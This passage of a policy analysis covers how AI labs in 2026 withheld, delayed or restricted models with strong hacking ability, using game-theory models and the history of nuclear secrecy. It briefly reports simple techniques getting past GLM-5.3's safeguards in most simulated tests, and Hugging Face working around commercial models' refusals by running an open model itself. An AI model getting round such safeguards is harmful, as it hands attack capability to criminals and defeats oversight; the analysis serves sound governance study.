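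When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and exploited 130 flaws on ExploitGym in six hours, up from 39. An earlier US government assessment had given Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld, 57.2 on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability, although the comparison is rough because the test set-ups differed.

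The increase can't have been a complete surprise, because Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers the plausible explanation that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai wanted.

Much of the launch resembled what the American labs had done. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and planned a "trusted access" programme for the most sensitive functions. It also opened a site for disclosing flaws, with more than 2,400 findings, and offered to scan open-source projects. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, noted that Z.ai's promise to widen access echoed the language of Project Glasswing. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying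 open weights.

Accounts differ on how much Z.ai restricted access to the model during those two weeks. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists prices for using the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and online service. Perhaps paying customers could use the model for ordinary work while only partners got the sensitive functions, in which case the delay mainly affected people who wanted to download the weights.

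The weights appeared on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could no longer control how people modified or used the model. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone who has downloaded the model can check the GLM-5.3 result.

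The critics' main complaint was that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. This complaint reflects the expectation that survived from 2019, that a developer should secure a model before releasing it. The criticism is better evidence for that older norm than for a new norm of withholding models.

#### What two weeks bought

The earlier formula for exposure shows roughly how much Z.ai's delay helped. Suppose again that defenders need 240 days to prepare, and that they started on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days later, so these defenders would be exposed for 97 days. Without the delay they would have been exposed for 111 days, so it cut their exposure by about an eighth. A defender who started only when Z.ai made its own announcement would be exposed for 226 days.

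Most of the head start therefore came from Anthropic's warning and the time Z.ai took to catch up. Two weeks is enough to fix some specific flaws the partners found, but not to rebuild a hospital's network.

#### Does restricted access favour large firms?

Z.ai didn't say that it delayed the release because it had adopted Anthropic's approach. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. Its founder, Tang Jie, argued more broadly in an internal memo, described in The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, that safety comes from wide participation and oversight rather than technological barriers. The argument may be right, but it also suits Z.ai's business, because the company spreads its models by giving them away.

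The break-in at Hugging Face supports it. To analyse the attack, the company had to submit large numbers of real attack commands to commercial models, whose filters blocked them. It switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, and completed the analysis. Willison quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while such policies restricted its own staff.

OpenAI's trusted access is meant to solve this problem, since approved defenders get fewer refusals. But a company must have applied before the attack, and a small one may not have thought to. Price matters too. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, while GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 and $4.40 through Z.ai's own service.

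Even with open weights, a small team needs expensive hardware to run GLM-5.3 privately, because the model takes up at least 217 GB, according to KIberblick. Criminals also get the same low price and freedom from filters as defenders. Z.ai has a good argument against limiting defensive help to a few dozen large organisations, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because a cheap hosted service with quick verification would meet most of the need Z.ai describes.

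#### Brockman's warning

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within days in a mid-August post. He wrote that open-weight models only months behind the best were already out, and that the next one would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", linking to GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* describes the post as advice to security teams. Brockman urged them to use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, and said ChatGPT had found 13 problems with his personal website in about 15 minutes.

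OpenAI sells tools for this, so Brockman had an interest in alarming people. But he admitted that the Hugging Face incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities. A lab that is willing to disclose its findings can still mislead people if its tests miss the danger.

As reported, the post warns of what will happen when such models spread but doesn't accuse Z.ai of breaking a rule. If labs already shared a norm against publishing weights like these, a rival who had just spent weeks strengthening a model's safeguards would probably have complained more sharply.

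### What each developer disclosed and limited

The table compares the best-documented releases. "Head start" means that defenders could use the ability before the public could.

| Developer and model | Reported the ability | Limited access | Let outsiders test first | Head start for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April) | Yes | The whole model | Yes | Yes, for months |
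| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April) | Yes | Only sensitive uses | Yes, at least for biology | Little, since the public got the model too |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (June) | Unclear | No | Unclear; CAISI finished its assessment three weeks after release | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber (August) | Yes, with the system card to follow | The whole model | Yes, selected customers | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August) | Yes | The weights, for two weeks | Yes, selected security partners | Two weeks |
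| OpenAI, Astra (September) | Yes, rated Critical | Only the strongest hacking uses | Yes | Yes, for those uses |

It is harder to tell whether Moonshot and DeepSeek, two other Chinese labs, adopted the practice. In July the US and UK institutes jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. CAISI reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2's, but that score includes partial progress. Kimi K3 didn't gain the ability to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so the institutes' test doesn't show that Moonshot invited scrutiny.

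DeepSeek's competitor Z.ai reports in its model card that DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, about one point behind GLM-5.3. DeepSeek usually publishes its weights, so Z.ai probably couldn't have kept this level of skill at finding flaws from the public on its own. But GLM-5.3 was well ahead of the other open-weight models Z.ai tested at exploiting flaws, which is harder than finding them.

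We have less evidence about Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Mistral. Some of them have signed CAISI's testing agreements or the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but a company could honour both without telling the public about a dangerous ability or delaying a release. We can't tell whether these five would follow Anthropic's practice until one of them announces a comparable ability or an outsider finds one in their models.

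### Why did the labs act alike?

Labs might have become more cautious because they copied one another, because they independently encountered the same risk, because governments pressed them, or because caution was good for business. Several of these explanations could apply to a single release, so the most useful evidence is what only one of them predicts.

#### Imitation

If one lab copied another, we would expect it to act later and to adopt details it didn't need. OpenAI's February scheme doesn't meet the first condition, because it came two months before the Mythos announcement and before Anthropic's own staff began using the model. OpenAI may have sped up the scheme's expansion in April because of Anthropic, but it didn't get the idea from Project Glasswing.

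GLM-5.3 is the best evidence of imitation. Z.ai had little practical reason to echo Anthropic's wording about widening access, and it could have tested the model with partners without publicising them. But "trusted access" is OpenAI's phrase, so Z.ai seems to have borrowed from both companies.

OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic. By the summer Anthropic had Fable 5, a model with safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, for vetted organisations. In October it added three tiers of access for security professionals. This arrangement looks more like OpenAI's system than like the original Glasswing. But Anthropic had already planned in April to develop safeguards and then release models of this class widely, so it might have adopted a similar system without OpenAI's example.

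#### The same risk, met separately

If labs respond to their own test results, they should tighten access when a model's abilities jump, whatever their rivals are doing. Z.ai's two releases fit this well. Project Glasswing was already two months old when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without a delay, so Anthropic's example wasn't enough by itself to make Z.ai wait. Z.ai delayed a release only when its own model's score for exploiting flaws had more than doubled. However, the break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two releases and may also have made Z.ai more careful.

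OpenAI's handling of Astra is also consistent with the company following its own framework rather than copying a rival. It had defined its Critical threshold by April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview, and the safeguards it added were the kind its framework already required. Internal records would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed that OpenAI or Z.ai planned a delay before hearing of a rival's delay.

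Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 posed similar risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI took different precautions with them, so the level of risk can't explain which precautions each lab chose.

#### Government pressure

If officials had pressured OpenAI into its decision, there should be a request or threat that came before it. The evidence from April looks more like OpenAI informing officials, and perhaps selling to them, than following their orders. OpenAI briefed US agencies, state governments and intelligence allies on GPT-5.4-Cyber in the week after launching the model, and demonstrated it to about 50 government defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Government applicants had to pass the same checks as commercial customers.

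Government pressure became a more plausible explanation later. In May OpenAI acknowledged that talks with federal and state security officials had informed its approach, and by August the US government was reviewing the most advanced models as part of their release. Officials may therefore have influenced the limits on Astra, though OpenAI attributes the limits to its own framework. A record of the review could settle the question if it showed that the limits changed after officials commented.

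Chinese officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's best open models. Z.ai might have hoped that a short safety delay would make such limits seem unnecessary. But it then published the weights worldwide, which the limits would have prevented, so it can't have been under very heavy pressure.

#### Commercial advantage

If caution is mainly good business, each lab should choose the kind that costs it least and relax it when customers object. OpenAI makes money from wide access, and it sold the model to everyone and verified only those who wanted more access. One commentator quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* called Daybreak a "bid to own the security developer toolchain". OpenAI also offers restricted access through security companies, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted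 hands* directs interested organisations to those companies or to its sales team. Z.ai depends on free downloads to win users, and it chose a two-week delay.

A dangerous reputation can also sell products. In June the Chinese security firm 360 promoted its own flaw-finding system as equal to Mythos, which it probably wouldn't have done if Anthropic's warning had deterred customers.

In early September, while OpenAI was warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, Anthropic was loosening its own in response to customers' complaints about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Both companies were preparing to go public. The change alone doesn't show that Anthropic put sales ahead of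 safety, since fewer mistaken refusals may be a real improvement.

Commercial advantage is a less convincing explanation for why the labs became cautious at all. OpenAI expected Astra's extra checks to annoy paying customers, and Anthropic gave up months of public sales of its best model. The labs' own test results probably explain most of the timing, while their business models explain why Anthropic withheld a model, OpenAI verified its users and Z.ai waited two weeks. Imitation seems to have most influenced how Z.ai presented its delay.

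## When does a voluntary norm hold once several developers are level?

A lab that is well ahead can withhold a dangerous model without thinking much about its rivals. Once several labs have the same ability, withholding protects defenders only until one of them publishes. The norm of withholding can still hold if labs gain little by publishing alone and trust one another to wait, but that trust is harder to sustain as more labs catch up. For hacking ability, a lab can currently expect roughly four to seven months before anyone can download a similar model.

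### Two labs with the same ability

Suppose two equal labs have each built a model that can break into industrial networks. Each must decide whether to withhold the model or publish it, without knowing what the other will do. If both withhold, defenders have time to prepare and each lab gets a payoff of 4. If both publish, each gets 2. A lab that withholds while the other publishes gets 0, since it loses customers and protects hardly anyone. These payoffs are invented to illustrate how the choice depends on what a lab gains by publishing alone.

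| What the lab does | Payoff if the rival withholds | Payoff if the rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds | 4 | 0 |
| Publishes, when going alone pays well | 5 | 2 |
| Publishes, when going alone pays badly | 3 | 2 |

If a lone publisher gets 5, each lab does better by publishing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival withholds, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival publishes. Both labs therefore publish and get 2, although both would have got 4 by withholding. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a lab that is certain its rival will withhold still does better by publishing.

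If a lone publisher gets only 3, the labs are in what economists call a stag hunt, where each wants to cooperate if the other will. Let *p* be the probability that the rival withholds. Withholding is then worth 4*p* on average, and publishing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Withholding pays if:

4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* ≥ 2/3

Two labs that would both rather wait may therefore publish anyway, because each is only 60% sure of the other.

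### What makes withholding pay

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield name five conditions that make labs more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, which is *p* in the game. The other four change the payoffs in favor of cooperation. In the stag hunt, a one-point change from any one of these four conditions lowers the trust a lab needs from 2/3 to 1/2.

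| Condition | Change in the game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both withhold: 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Lone withholder: 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Lone publisher: 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Both publish: 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

Reducing the loss to a lab that withholds alone isn't enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma, and neither is making joint publication worse. A lab that trusts its rival to withhold would still get 5 for publishing and only 4 for withholding. Somebody has to raise the reward for withholding together or cut the reward for publishing alone.

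A lab that breaks the norm alone usually gains customers, because they want the best model and will switch to get it. Other labs can limit their losses to such a rival by selling their models with the most dangerous uses blocked, as OpenAI does, but this keeps the full ability from the public only if the blocks work.

Liability could directly reduce the reward for publishing. If a lone publisher expected legal claims worth 2 points, its payoff would fall from 5 to 3 and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Liability deters the first publisher most, because once several equal models are available, a hospital that suffers an attack may be unable to show which one the attacker used. Reputation has a similar effect if customers, staff or officials blame the lab that broke the norm, but a lab that presents openness as a principle may instead gain admirers by publishing.

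It also matters whether labs can see what their rivals do, because they make the same choice again with each new model. Suppose that a lab publishes alone once, gets 5, and its rival then publishes every time, so that both get 2 from then on. If the lab values each future round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, it does better to keep withholding when:

4/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ 1/3

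Even labs in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore hold back if they care moderately about the future and notice a breach quickly. If a breach went unnoticed for four rounds, *δ* would have to be at least 0.76. A breach by public release would be visible within hours. The argument fails for a lab that thinks the next model will decide the race, or that may run out of money before the next round, because such a lab has little reason to care about retaliation.

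### Why silence is harder to police

The same game describes the norm of disclosure, except that a lab breaks this norm by staying silent rather than by publishing. If only one lab discloses a dangerous capability, it may attract regulators and worry its customers while its silent rival keeps selling. But silence is much harder to detect than a release. Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, and a silent lab loses 4 points if somebody exposes it.

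| Chance of exposure | Payoff for silence if the rival tells | Payoff for silence if the rival is silent | When telling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 | Never |
| 30% | 3.8 | 0.8 | If the rival tells with a probability of at least 80% |
| 40% | 3.4 | 0.4 | If the rival tells with a probability of at least 40% |
| 50% | 3 | 0 | Always, or at worst it makes no difference |

If the chance of exposure is below 25%, a lab does better by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Between 25% and 50%, a small increase in that chance greatly changes how much trust the labs need. Whistleblowers and outside testers therefore matter more to whether labs disclose dangerous capabilities than to whether they hold back. They are also least likely to catch a lab that never releases its model.

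Disclosure is easier than the table suggests, for two reasons. When one lab discloses, journalists and officials ask the others about their own models, so labs that stay quiet are more likely to be exposed. Disclosure may also be good advertising. If a lab that disclosed alone got 3 rather than 0, it would do better to disclose whenever it expected its rival to stay silent. The advertising value probably helps explain why labs have been fairly forthcoming about their models' hacking abilities, which security firms will pay for. There is no such market for a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, so labs have more reason to keep quiet about it.

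### One optimist is enough

With more than two labs, a single lab that publishes can undo the restraint of all the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone cares only about the common good. In the paper's model, each party's estimate of the value of an action, such as publishing a finding, equals the true value plus a random error, and the party acts if its estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the party most likely to take it is the one that overestimates its value the most.

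If each of *N* parties has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each lab independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing a harmful finding, the chance that at least one publishes it is 19% with two labs, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even if no lab is reckless or biased. A lab has a 10% chance of publishing when the harm would be about 1.3 times the typical error in its estimate, so it can make this mistake about something clearly harmful.

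The formula assumes that the labs' errors are independent, which is probably too pessimistic because the labs run similar tests, hire from the same group of people and read one another's arguments. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them publishes would stay at 10% however many labs there were. If half of each lab's 10% came from an error that they all share, the chance with five labs would be about 28%. But the model also leaves out money and fame, which would raise the figure.

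By the same formula, withholding in the stag hunt becomes harder to justify as labs are added. Suppose a lab gets 4 only if all the others withhold. With five labs that each have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that the other four all withhold is 0.9^4, or 65.6%, just below the two thirds needed to make withholding worthwhile. A lab could therefore be 90% sure that each rival, taken separately, will withhold and still have reason to publish. With ten labs, it would need to be nearly 96% sure of each for withholding to be worthwhile.

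The same arithmetic favors disclosure. If five labs find the same dangerous capability and each has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, there is a 41% chance that the public learns of it. One lab's disclosure is enough to warn defenders that such models exist, although the other labs can still stay silent about their own.

#### Remedies

One of the three kinds of remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which should correct some of the errors. This is difficult for labs because the evidence may be what they are trying to keep secret, and a lab may not know which rivals have the same finding.

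A lab can also correct for the problem without talking to other labs. Before publishing, it would assume that every other lab had considered the same question and decided not to publish, and ask what it might have missed. In one version of the model, when two parties face the choice, each should act only if its estimate of the value exceeds 0.54 times the typical error. With four parties, the estimate should exceed the typical error itself. To use this method, a lab needs a rough idea of how many others face the choice, and it must be willing to distrust its own judgement, which ambitious companies may not be.

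The remaining approach is for a lab to keep its opinion but leave the decision to others, for example through a regulator or a majority vote of those able to publish. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting, though nobody is likely to adopt it. If a vote is impossible, a lab can choose to publish only if it believes most of its peers would approve.

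Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among labs that already have the dangerous model may favour publication, because it leaves out labs that decided not to build one. A lab might also take part while intending to ignore the result. Deferring to national law can solve the problem within one country, but if the labs are in different countries, such as the United States and China, the most permissive country would decide for everyone.

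A reasonable objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes how often people invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. This objection is stronger against enforced silence than against holding back, because an employee can tell the public that a lab has hidden a dangerous model, as Ellsberg informed the public, without posting the attack code.

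AI experts disagree about the value of publishing, in line with the model's assumption. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in the level of risk. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, he largely stood by this but said he was nervous and unsure that "fine" was the right word. If Lambert ran one of five equally capable labs, the other four labs' caution might do little to prevent a release.

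### How labs come to expect restraint

The game takes a lab's trust in its rivals as given. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) offers an account of where such expectations come from, though it is about states rather than companies. It divides a norm's life into three stages. First, a few committed people try to persuade others that a practice is right, usually with the help of an organisation that gives them a platform. If enough states adopt the norm, a "cascade" follows, in which others join largely to look respectable. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

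Finnemore and Sikkink observe that a norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It also matters whether they include "critical" states, whose refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. In the campaign against landmines, for example, support from Britain and France counted for more than support from a country that had never made landmines.

A simple example shows why early followers are important. Suppose one of five labs withholds unconditionally, and the other four withhold only once they see one, two, three and four others doing so, respectively. The first lab's withholding prompts the second to join, then the third, until all five withhold. But if the second lab needs to see two others instead of one, no other lab joins and the first withholds alone. The labs' attitudes are almost the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only the outcome would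 greatly misjudge how much support the norm had.

The account fits a norm of disclosing findings better than a norm of withholding models. If a third of labs published their findings, the silence of the rest would look odd, and each additional lab that joined would tell the public something. Withholding works only if every lab with an equally capable model takes part. If nine of ten labs withhold and the tenth publishes its weights, attackers have what they need. Companies also differ from states in that they can go bankrupt, and public approval doesn't cover their computing costs.

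### How long is it worth holding back?

Instead of publishing a model or withholding it from everybody, a lab can give it to defenders early, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues analyse this choice as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and announces how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it. The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws.

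The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker can also wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the model the player is using. For example, an attacker's weekly chance of completing an exploit for a known flaw is 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview.

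A step with a weekly chance *κ* of being completed takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so we can add up these averages to see roughly who finishes first. This estimate leaves out the players' strategies and the attacker's option of studying the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender's patch ships after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
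| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both attackers and defenders Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.6 helps attackers more, partly because defenders have more steps to complete and partly because the new model's biggest improvement is in writing exploits. Defenders gain from having the better model first, so the gap between the two sides' models matters more than how capable the models are overall.

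The full game gives the same result. When both sides move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changes. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the frequency is 0.26. The lab's best choice is to give defenders a head start of 24 weeks when there are two flaws and about 12 weeks when there is one. Withholding the model from both sides is worse than either head start because it creates no gap between defender and attacker.

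#### How far to trust the 168 days

Landolt and colleagues based the weekly chances on estimates rather than measurements. They asked GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, to play five security experts, each estimating from the same benchmark results how often each step would succeed. They then varied the estimates according to how much the experts disagreed, and found that some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases. But one model played all five experts, so they may share its mistakes, and their disagreement could be much smaller than the real uncertainty.

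The length of the head start also depends on how much the lab loses with each week of delay. No public data exist on this, so the researchers tried a range of values and chose one at which the decision was not trivial. The advice to let defenders go first seems fairly robust, because it follows from defenders having more tasks to complete. The figure of 168 days does not seem robust, and the researchers themselves say that the model identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration.

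Two further assumptions make the lab in the game more patient than a real one would be. It counts the defender's losses in full as its own, whereas a company might count a tenth of them. It also has no competitors, because the researchers leave competition for future work. If a rival sold an equally capable model without safeguards in week 2, the gap would close that week. For the other 22 weeks, the original lab would bear the losses from the delay without protecting anybody. A lab that foresaw this would plan a shorter head start, or none.

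### How long does a head start last in practice?

The best evidence comes from comparing open-weight and closed models. An attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so withholding a closed model stops offering protection by the time an equally capable open-weight model is released, if not sooner. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

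| Open-weight model, 2026 | Test | Closed level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence because it has few such tests and a model may stall because of poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

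Tests by AISI and CAISI put GLM-5.2 well behind Mythos Preview. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, concluded on 1 July that GLM-5.2 had already caught up with Mythos at finding flaws. The main test behind this claim was narrower than those by AISI and CAISI. It covered one type of flaw, and its published comparison was with Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool.

The lag has stayed at several months with later models. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did so. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models by then. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could solve long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model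 had solved by the end of 2025, though the closed models were still more reliable.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index of several hacking tests to place it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Taken literally, this means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but that test covers only writing exploits, and GLM-5.3 may be weaker elsewhere. Results from Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, partly support this reading. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though this was still the best result for any open-weight model.

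So Anthropic's head start over open-weight models lasted 143 days for writing exploits, and probably longer for complete attacks. The 143 days are close to the 168 days in the release game, a period that would have ended on 22 September. Anthropic accepts that its head start is over. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Most predictions at the time slightly overestimated how long the lead would last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in May that defenders had six to twelve months, according to Sivesind. In June, David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, put America's general lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Epoch AI found in May that the lag in general ability, rather than in hacking, had averaged only four months since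 January.

The head start over a closed rival can be much shorter. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and from then on the protection depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's restraint.

If defenders need 240 days to prepare, as in the earlier examples, and the lag is four to seven months, they will be exposed for about one to four months even if every closed lab withholds its model. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

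The lag could also grow. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and if open-weight developers keep to their recent pace, they should match it between January and early April 2027. But that pace was measured on steady improvements, and a sudden jump may take longer to copy.

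### What if a rival stops waiting?

Some labs have said in advance that they may lower their own safeguards if a competitor does. When OpenAI published its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite said "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google's 2025 framework said that its own adoption of the rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

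The usual argument for these clauses is that a lab's caution achieves little once another developer has released a model with the same dangerous capabilities. Attackers would use the other model, and the careful lab would lose customers and, with them, some of its influence over how the technology develops.

A threat to follow can also stop a rival from moving first. If each lab in the earlier prisoner's dilemma can respond halfway through the period in which a model makes money, a lone publisher gets 5 for half the time and 2 for the rest. Its average of 3.5 is less than the 4 it would get if both labs withheld. A lab that withholds while its rival publishes now averages 1 rather than 0, so the clause also makes it safer to start withholding. A lab then does at least as well by withholding if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that its rival will withhold, the same threshold as in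 the stag hunt.

The clause deters a rival only if the rival cares whether OpenAI relaxes its safeguards. A developer that gives its weights away to win users may not care, and may not think about OpenAI at all. The clause would then lower standards at several labs without deterring anyone. The least careful developer with a comparable model would in effect set the standard for all the others.

The claim that a second dangerous model adds little risk is also doubtful. The second model may be easier to use, better at a particular kind of attack, or available to far more people. The lab making this judgement would profit from a relaxed rule. It could also be wrong about what its rival has done, especially if the rival's safeguards are secret. If each of two labs had a 5% chance every three months of wrongly deciding that the other had relaxed its rule, the chance of at least one such mistake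 within a year would be 34%.

OpenAI's clause guards against some of this. The company says that before relaxing its rules, it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition prevents a spiral, because two labs can't keep undercutting each other if each must stay the more careful one, but OpenAI could still settle only slightly above a very low standard. The public announcement is probably the more useful condition, since other labs could check the evidence before relaxing their own rules. Anthropic's old clause similarly said the company would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

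## Have rival researchers managed to keep dangerous results quiet?

Rival researchers have sometimes kept dangerous results quiet, but rarely through a private agreement alone. In 1939, an appeal for silence about nuclear fission failed within weeks, but a review system run with the journals' help worked from 1940 until the end of the war. A voluntary scheme for cryptography had little effect in the 1980s, and a US advisory board gave up on censoring two flu papers in 2012. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding details of weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, with the US government's help, but within days outsiders had guessed roughly where the weaknesses were.

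### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released two or more neutrons, these could split more atoms. Such a chain reaction might power a bomb.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a physicist in Paris who was well placed to look for neutrons released by fission. Szilard raised the idea of keeping the results out of the journals and promised to cable if physicists in America agreed to do so. Joliot-Curie didn't reply. On 18 March, he, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published evidence of the neutrons in *Nature*.

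Two teams at Columbia University, one with Szilard and one with Enrico Fermi, found the same thing that month. They asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers, although Fermi disliked secrecy. Szilard's allies then urged the French to hold back further results, and the British physicist Patrick Blackett expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.

In early April the French refused. They called the proposal reasonable but too late, because the American press already knew of related work at a laboratory in Washington. They also pointed out that Szilard's cable had never arrived. On 22 April they published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive.

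The French had never joined an agreement, so they broke none. They had reasons to publish, since Joliot believed in open science and the group wanted credit. But their reply suggests they might have waited if they had trusted everyone else to wait. That trust would have been hard to justify, because three teams had the result within weeks and any good laboratory with uranium and a neutron source could repeat the work.

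#### A committee with the editors' help

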